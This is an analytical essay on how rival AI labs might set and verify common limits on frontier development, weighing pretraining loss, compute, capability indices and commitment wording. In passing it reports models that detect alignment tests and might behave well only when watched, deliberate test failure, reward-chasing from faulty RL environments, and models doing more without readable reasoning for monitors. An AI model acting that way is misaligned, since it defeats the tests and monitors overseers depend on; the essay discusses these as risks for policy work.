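Pachocki wants labs to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, lists his reasons. Perplexity sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. A lab can also measure it before RL begins, which is when some of the risk may enter.

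OpenAI's first figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

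That window is the closest OpenAI has come to putting a number on the common limits, which labs would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. The labs would have to choose each limit without knowing what capabilities models would have beyond it. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

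Rival labs may not have long to choose a common measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague at METR analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, these drops would take about a year and a half and almost two and a half years.

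The recent rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. If so, the curve steepened because a backlog cleared, and it could flatten again. The capability scores of OpenAI's models sped up much less than their loss fell, so it is also hard to say what a further drop of 0.03 in loss would bring.

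The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. He also notes that the curve barely moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, though few users of both would conclude that OpenAI had made no progress in that time.

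### Two curves on two scales

Kaplan replied to OpenAI's disclosure with one of his own. On Anthropic's scale, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all scored 0.279. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, is at 0.237, and the strongest internal model reached 0.225 in November.

Anthropic's much lower figure (0.225, against OpenAI's 0.732) doesn't mean its models are better. Each lab tests its models on its own code (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026) and uses its own units (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026), so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

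Labs split text into tokens of different lengths. A longer token contains more to predict, so a loss per token is hard to interpret unless one knows how much text a token holds. *Bits per byte* avoids this problem by measuring loss per byte of text, where a byte is one character of ordinary English or code. Dividing the loss in nats per token by 0.693 gives bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte.

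| Average bytes per token | Loss in nats per token | Loss in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

Two labs that both report 0.90 could therefore have models of very different quality. A lab could also lower its figure from 0.90 to 0.675 by switching to shorter tokens, without predicting text any better. That drop is nearly as large as the fall in OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5.

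OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its figures may not correct for this. If each new token held 5% more text, a model that had improved to 0.86 would appear to be at 0.90 in uncorrected figures, which would understate its progress.

Labs that measure capability in bits per byte still have to choose which text to use. Repetitive code is easier to predict than inventive code. A model trained on other parts of a company's codebase has also learned that company's coding habits, so OpenAI's models would have an advantage on OpenAI's code, and Claude would have one on Anthropic's.

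OpenAI's loss fell by 19% between GPT-4o in May 2024 and its internal model in November 2026. Anthropic's loss also fell by 19% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and its own November model. Changing the units wouldn't affect these percentages. But part of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how large that part is for either lab's code. If Anthropic's unavoidable loss were 0.10, the part that its researchers could reduce would have fallen by 30%.

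Anthropic's curve also bears on gw's argument, because it steepened too, and OpenAI's backlog can't explain that. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year in the two years to February 2025 and, counting the internal models, at an annual rate of about 0.043 between April and November 2026. This steepening was much milder than OpenAI's.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. His simplest objection is that loss can't measure what models gain from RL. He supports this with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table also shows public scores for the same models from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index.

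| Model | Pretraining loss (each lab's own scale) | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher on capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The public capability scores agree closely with Anthropic's private index, so this mismatch between loss and capability isn't specific to a rival's measure.

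OpenAI's partial answer is that loss measures how good a starting point a lab has for further training. RL might have turned GPT-4.5 into a stronger model than o3. A limit on loss would then restrict what a lab could build later, even if loss ranked finished models in the wrong order. Pachocki also proposed basing limits on loss together with other measurements, so Kaplan's examples are mainly evidence against using loss alone.

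Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on loss could slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He modelled each one's ECI score as a linear function of its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. If those trends carried over to the leading labs, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

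Ivanov isn't sure they would carry over. Labs under such a limit would move researchers and computing power into RL, and progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than it was when they could improve both. But he points out that halving the pace might be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount to slow down.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan also warns that a lab could raise its reported loss while giving up almost nothing. Companies want high scores on most tests, but a lab approaching a limit on loss wants to look less capable than it is. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model. A lab could change how it reduces the *learning rate* (the size of each training adjustment) towards the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train a model simply to predict the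 next token. It could also leave the test text in a format the model hasn't learned to expect.

None of these has to be deliberate fraud, since a lab may have other reasons for each. A cruder trick shows how easy the effect is to produce. Suppose a model moves 5% of its probability at every step from real tokens to a meaningless one that never occurs. Its loss rises by 0.05, which is about four months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, but it still ranks every real token in the same order. Ivanov's more extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is.

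Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't notice if it were higher, but they would notice if a lab lowered its capability score by making the product worse. The lab could instead lie about the score or train the model to fail tests on purpose, but Kaplan thinks auditors are more likely to catch a lie than a convenient choice of training method.

### Would a limit push labs towards something worse?

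Kaplan's remaining objection is that labs barred from improving pretraining will apply more RL to smaller and cheaper models. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense training on a badly designed reward teaches a model to chase scores. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

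His evidence comes from four Claude models that went into later training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so behaviour improved as the pretrained model got larger and stronger.

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the evidence is weak because it covers only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. In research listed in METR's *Notes* (2026), Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that can detect when its behaviour is being checked could get Fable 5.2's score by behaving well only during tests. Lab A had the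 same doubt about the ten clean audits.

OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he replies that better pretraining also improves the monitoring models. Neither lab has shown which effect is larger. Both agree that labs must avoid runaway self-improvement, but a common unit would not settle their disagreement about which stage of training is riskier.

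### Anthropic's counter-proposal

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. Embedded evaluators would test the internal models most likely to accelerate AI research, and labs would adopt a waiting period like Anthropic's before using new models in their own research. Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative metric, and within four days it had named several.

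Several measures are harder to game than one, but the labs must also agree on how to combine them. Suppose there are four measures, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. If a limit applies as soon as any one measure passes its threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and Lab B would object. If the limit applies only when all four pass, Lab A would object because a lab could escape the limit by gaming whichever measure is easiest to game.

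### What a common test would need

Labs could still make loss comparable with methods like those in Ivanov's study. He corrected for differences in tokens and used only text that appeared after every model's training data ended. He divided nine datasets into three mixes (web pages, code and miscellaneous text) and got much the same result with each. OpenAI's choice of code may therefore matter less than its critics fear, although he didn't test OpenAI's models.

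Anyone can run Ivanov's models, but the leading labs keep their pretrained models private, so a neutral tester would have to measure them inside each company. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do this without copying the model or learning how the lab trained it, because they need only the probabilities the model assigns to the test text.

The text must be new to every lab, and it can stay secret only until the first lab's computers process it, so the tester would need a fresh batch for each round. Some batches would be harder than others, so the tester should also run a few older models on every batch and adjust the results so that those models get the same scores as before. Epoch AI's index already works similarly, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

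Labs could dispute a result over contamination, which means that a model has already seen the test text in training. On most tests, a lab gains by hiding contamination, but a lab that had just crossed a limit would want to prove it, because then the low loss would only show that the model had memorised the text. The labs should agree beforehand on what evidence of contamination would excuse a result, and on an immediate retest with different text.

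The labs must also decide which model counts. If a limit covers only released models, Anthropic is at 0.237, but it already has an internal model at 0.225 that its researchers can use to build the next one. The term "pretrained model" also needs a definition. Reducing the learning rate at the end of pretraining lowers the loss, so a lab could submit the version from just before that step. Kaplan foresees labs moving some ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where a test of the pretrained model would miss it. A rule covering the best version a lab had at any stage would close both loopholes, but the tester would have to see every version.

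### Other measures

A limit needs a measure that rivals can compare, that they can't easily game, and that rises with the danger.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to compare across labs because an operation is the same everywhere. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, in many cases far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single run, since better methods now contribute more than extra computing power. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. A lower threshold would cover today's models, but improving methods would gradually make it ineffective too.

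A capability index covers what compute and loss leave out. The ECI, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* presents as a single scale for comparing models over time, treats each benchmark like a question in an exam. In its basic form, the statistical model gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predicts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

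It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. This puts two systems on the same scale even if they haven't taken all the same tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap.

The reference page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing scores from Anthropic's version directly with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and few results connect them to the public ones. The scores for older models in the table above match well, but a newer model's score may depend much more on tests that outsiders can't see. Anthropic gives GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4 and Fable 5.2 179.4, but that three-point gap could easily come from testing Claude models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with their public ones.

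Even the public index is imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so that interval represents about five months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives better estimates of this uncertainty. Such changes help research, but they could also alter what a promise to stop at 185 means, so the labs would have to name a version of the index. They would also have to agree on a fixed list of benchmarks, because the result can depend on the benchmarks chosen. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

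METR's *time horizon* measures capability in hours, a more familiar unit that means the same to everyone. It is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The ability to work alone for a long time is also closer than an exam score to what Amodei fears from a swarm of agents. But the result depends on which tasks METR picks and how it fits the curve. A model can also pass a test without doing the job well enough. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests of one popular coding benchmark.

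The speed-up that AI gives to AI research is the measure closest to the danger that both labs name. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that it deserves at least as much attention as model performance. It is also the hardest measure to compare between labs. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone were making its researchers more than twice as productive. Another lab could count code differently or choose a busier year as its baseline. Better evidence exists inside the labs, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

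| Measure | Can rivals compare it? | Can a lab game it? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Only on common text, in bits per byte | Yes, cheaply | In part, since it misses RL |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, by splitting up the training | Less each year, as methods improve |
| Capability index | Yes, with the same tests and settings | Yes, but usually at the cost of a worse product or a lie | Fairly well for general ability |
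| Time horizon | Yes, if one tester uses the same tasks | As with a capability index | Fairly well for independent work |
| Speed-up of AI research | Barely | Yes, through the choice of baseline | Most directly, for runaway self-improvement |

Compute and loss are useful as early warnings because a lab can measure them before a model is finished. Limits are better based on a time horizon or a capability index, provided an outsider runs the tests. Research speed matters most, but rivals could not check the figures themselves, so they would need evaluators whose judgement they trust.

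All five concern what AI can do, so Labs A and B could agree that a model had a loss of 0.70 and still disagree about D. A common measure lets A check whether B kept its promise, but doesn't give B a reason to keep it.

### What publishing a figure signals

Publishing its loss figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, but that alone doesn't show that it would keep a promise. Rivals can infer a lab's intentions from its publishing only if publishing is less worthwhile for a lab that intends to break its promise than for one that intends to keep it.

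The payoffs in the worked example are discouraging because a rival's pause is worth slightly more to Lab B if B plans to race (12.5 units) than if it plans to pause (10.5 units). Suppose B expects that publishing its loss will make its rival 20 percentage points more likely to pause. Publishing then brings B 2.1 units if it intends to pause too and 2.5 if it intends to race. If disclosure also reduced B's payoff by 2.3 units, an honest lab that intended to pause would have reason not to publish, while a dishonest lab that intended to race would still gain from publishing.

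Publishing may also hurt a lab less than it seems. Good figures can impress investors and recruits, and OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed that they had internal models stronger than any they had released. But a rival that learns it is behind might speed up.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's figures with its own within two weeks, which is some evidence that each lab will share if the other does. The disclosures also give outsiders a record against which to check later claims. But the figures come from the labs themselves and don't include either lab's estimate of D.

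A lab that kept publishing would give a stronger signal than one that disclosed a single result. Suppose several labs agreed to stop at 0.70 on a common test and to report every new model. A lab that went on to 0.69 would have to report its own breach, stop reporting or lie. A lab that stayed within the limit would face none of these choices, and a single disclosure doesn't create this difference between them. OpenAI and Anthropic could begin before any common test exists, since each would only have to continue a series it has already started. Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its figures as well.

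## The definitions and standards a commitment needs

Even if every lab reported its models' scores on the same scale, a promise to slow down would still contain terms that test scores can't define. For example, Anthropic promised on 30 November that for the first 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of ...", it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

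Amodei presents this as one of several voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it later (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The promise doesn't depend on what other labs do, but a rival considering matching it would want to know exactly what Anthropic had given up.

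### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. For legislation, Amodei suggests a longer initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The additional 46 to 76 days therefore depend on a law that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and that research makes no progress during each wait. The promise would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, and he considers both assumptions generous. His deeper, moral objection is that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same. Lab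 A already behaves like this, and Häggström would demand it of Lab B as well.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are less dismissive, although their estimate of the delay is smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the 14 days "non-negligible". His group's model predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The two-week wait to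 use the best research assistant may therefore matter more than the six-week delay in pretraining.

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it applies to every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic's wording doesn't guarantee that, and a long wait that rarely applied could achieve less than a short one that applied every time.

### What a rival could dispute

"The frontier" can mean Anthropic's own best model, the best released model from any lab, or the best model anywhere, including secret ones. On Anthropic's capability index, its best released model scores 179.4 and OpenAI's scores 176.4. Suppose OpenAI made the same promise and then trained a model that scored 178. OpenAI would have to wait if "the frontier" meant its own best model, but not if it meant the industry's best. If unreleased models count, no outsider knows where the industry's frontier is.

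The promise also sets no minimum size for an advance. A lab might reasonably ignore tiny improvements and wait only when a model beats the previous one by at least 3 points. But it could then improve its models in steps of 2.9 points and never have to wait. At the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year, it would take such a step about every nine weeks. The labs could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. The second step would then count as a gain of 5.8 points and require a wait.

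"After training" is harder to define, because modern training has several stages and may never finish. Suppose a lab finishes pretraining a model on 1 January and reinforcement learning on 15 February. If training ended with pretraining, the 14-day wait ends on 15 January, before the model is a useful research assistant, so the lab gives up little by waiting. If it ended with reinforcement learning, the wait ends on 1 March. On a literal reading, the lab could also use an unfinished version on 14 February, because the 14 days would not have begun. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, but a competitor's lawyer could read the commitment that way.

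The ban on capabilities research depends on what the research is "aimed at", which outsiders can't observe. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used their models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters training data, which he regards as mundane. Yet faster operations let a company run more experiments, and better data improves its models. A rival could also ask whether the ban lets Anthropic train the next model on the new model's answers, which arguably isn't research, or use the new model to improve itself, since it might not count as a "future" model.

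Amodei's proposal for legislation is worded slightly differently from the voluntary promise. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and forbids using them to improve future *frontier* models, whereas the promise covers improvements to any future model. A lab that used its new model to improve a small, non-frontier one would break the promise but not the proposed law.

The promise forbids only capabilities research, so it permits safety and security work, which there are good reasons to allow. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during the pretraining delay. A stronger model could help find more. But safety research often improves capabilities too. If a safety team asks the new model to find faulty reinforcement-learning environments, fixing them may make the next Claude both better behaved and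 more capable. Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that advance deep learning and alignment together. A lab with that aim could describe almost any project as safety research.

The wording also doesn't require Anthropic to learn anything during the 14 days, and the wait ends on schedule whatever its staff have found. OpenAI instead required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before broader use inside the company, however long that took. Each lab could think its own rule was stricter.

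### The minimum list

To turn these disputes into questions with answers, two labs need eight definitions.

| Definition | What it has to settle | What the labs must define first |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Which systems and which saved versions count | Nothing |
| Test procedure | Who tests them, on what, and with which settings | Covered model |
| Trigger | Which result brings the promise into force | Test procedure |
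| Required action and deadline | What the lab must stop doing, from when and until when | Trigger |
| Exceptions | Which uses remain allowed | Required action |
| Breach | Which observable facts count as breaking the promise | Required action, deadline and exceptions |
| Who decides disputes | Whose reading is final, and what they may inspect | Nothing |
| Revision | How the wording can change, and what applies meanwhile | Nothing |

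The labs should start by defining the covered model, since a mistake there affects everything that depends on it. They should also choose a test before arguing about which score will serve as the trigger, since a score means nothing without a test.

The labs can settle the last two rows at any time, and should do so early. An arbitrator with access to a lab's records can fill gaps in the other six definitions, including gaps that nobody foresaw. The labs can then sensibly leave rare cases undefined, as contract theorists recommend when a clause costs more to write than it saves. Without an arbitrator, each lab will interpret its own promise.

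Some lists of this kind focus on the required action. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes naming risky research activities, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies that pass a threshold to move resources elsewhere, such as to safety research or new uses for existing AI. IFP concedes that capabilities might still improve much faster under such a rule than they do today. A rival that expected "pacing" to mean slower progress could therefore be disappointed even if everyone complied, which is a good reason for a commitment to specify the required action instead of using the word "pacing".

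Exceptions need the most careful drafting because they give a lab the easiest way to escape a commitment without lying. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a lab commit to a speed limit but make an exception if keeping to it would put the lab behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". This is another form of the rival-matching clauses that some labs already have. Whether the limit constrains the lab then depends on who has to be convinced that the competitor is less cautious. If it is the lab itself, the lab may be able to use the exception whenever it wants to exceed the limit.

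The labs don't have to agree on the probability of catastrophe. Lab A puts it at 0.30 and Lab B at 0.05, but both can read a log and see that somebody used a new model for research on the ninth day. Their probabilities affect whether they will sign, how long a wait they will accept and how large a penalty B needs, but not whether a breach occurred.

The labs also don't have to agree on the meaning of *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the usual name for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because none of the eight definitions depends on it. The term caused difficulty in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, since some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This settled who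 would decide, although the companies still had no simple test for AGI.

### One hazard in three frameworks

Most labs have already published rules about dangerous capabilities, so they have something to build on. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such rules, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve had published a policy by the time of its comparison. The policies have much the same outline. Companies test their models for severe risks, and if a model reaches a threshold, they protect it better against theft and misuse. But the policies don't share definitions, as their treatment of automated AI research shows.

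*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would have taken two at the earlier rate. For the doubling to count, Anthropic must observe or expect it, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely.

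OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if the company can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also has two levels. The first applies when AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–24 rate, and the second when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

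| Company | Acceleration that counts | Full automation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | Replaces all its research staff | Records of critical development work, AI monitoring for insider threats, security research, alignment assessments |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times the 2024 pace, for its Critical level | A superhuman research scientist | Stronger security at High; at Critical, a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
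| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | For example, twice the 2020–24 pace | Replaces any one team that improves AI | Stronger protection of the model against theft, and more of it at the second level |

OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. A lab that cut this to ten weeks would have doubled its pace. That could cross Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's, but it would still be far from OpenAI's Critical level. The baselines differ too. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the 2020–24 average, twice that average is only 1.33 times the 2024 pace.

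The consequences differ even more. Depending on its policy, a company that has crossed its threshold for automated research may have to keep better records, tighten security or stop. So if each lab promised to act when it crossed its own threshold, the promises would sound reciprocal but commit the labs to very different things.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attached a firmer consequence to passing a capability threshold. Anthropic could deploy or even store a model that had passed one only after putting the required safeguards in place. The current version separates what Anthropic will do from more demanding measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

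The companies can reconcile their terms through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has published preliminary taxonomies of safety evaluations, including one for biological risks. They group tests by type, so two labs can tell whether they are running comparable ones. This helps with the test procedure in the minimum list, but a taxonomy doesn't specify which result should make a lab stop.

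### Six days in November

The threshold for automated research was first really tested in early November, when several people who had read the same definition reached different conclusions. On 5 November METR published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold by mid-July. A day later, Cotra (2026) gave a firmer verdict in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using only the public evidence. Yet Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed it.

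On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based that conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

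As Zinner points out, the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. There is also a good reason to let a forecast count. By the time benchmarks reveal an acceleration, the research that caused it is over, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had once noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But a rival can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts are among the material that METR could not publish.

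A trigger based on a forecast works well for a company that wants early warning, but between rivals it lets each lab decide when its own promise applies. Two labs could keep the early warning by having an outside evaluator make the forecast, or by using the forecast only to start more frequent testing and making the promise depend on the test results.

The labs would also need a duty to notify each other. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a rival that didn't read securities filings could have missed it.

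### Definitions that change

Anthropic's policy also shows how often a careful company has to rewrite its terms. Anthropic issued five versions in less than five months, from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 on 8 July.

One of those changes fixed an ambiguity that would have mattered a great deal between rivals. Version 3.0 defined the threshold for automated research as fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–24 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first. Suppose the pace of progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, growing with the square root of each. Doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace would require quadrupling their productivity.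 A lab could therefore have passed the productivity version of the threshold long before it reached the capabilities version.

Numerical thresholds still need revision. Under Anthropic's precise 2023 test for dangerous autonomy, a model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of a list of tasks, where passing meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* objected that this threshold was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Anthropic's current definition is closer to what people fear but much harder to test. The labs could use a numerical test as the trigger and a broader description of the danger to guide whoever revises the number.

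Even the word "every" can be ambiguous in a commitment. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended, a delay that hardly matters. It then clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months.

A company bound only by its own policy can fix such problems whenever it likes, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the changes. But a rival that relies on the policy needs protection against a lab changing the wording because it has become inconvenient. More changes are coming, since Anthropic plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

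### What the law already defines

Legal definitions would give labs' promises a firmer base, because labs can't rewrite a statute. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all define which models they cover. Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
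|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ |
| Harm in question | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | 100 people or $1 billion as first passed; amendments brought it closer to California's | The Code names four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
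| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A company can satisfy all the deadlines by meeting the shortest, so their differences matter less than the conflicting definitions of a covered model. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed dangerous enough for special duties in Europe but isn't a frontier model in California. If a lab promised to wait before using any new model that safety law singles out, the promise would cover this model under the European definition but not under California's.

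California's definition does help with the question of when training ends. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training by adding their computing power to that of the original run. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions. A pact between labs could copy both ideas.

None of these laws defines capabilities research or bans it for any length of time. They deal mainly with risk assessments, published safety plans and incident reports. The safety plans do overlap, and METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that marks which passages come from the European Code and which from SB 53, so a company can answer to both in one document.

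### Who is writing the standards

Somebody still has to turn terms like "loss of control" into tests, and in the United States that job falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the proposal and found that it depends on definitions and measurements that don't exist yet. The rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI left undefined. No agreed methods exist for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and CAISI would have to develop them later with the companies it measures.

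Defining these terms could take years. The Institute compares OpenAI's term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 American law that requires companies to report critical cyber incidents. Four years after the law passed, nobody had settled which incidents it covered. The Institute worries most that Congress will override the state laws before CAISI has finished its work, which could leave a period with no usable definitions.

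OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about that risk. OpenAI would build on the state laws and then have federal law replace them. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is rigorous, and only for the specific functions that regime takes over, with any ambiguity resolved in the states' favour. They also disagree about the evaluator's power. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic would let the government block or reverse a release.

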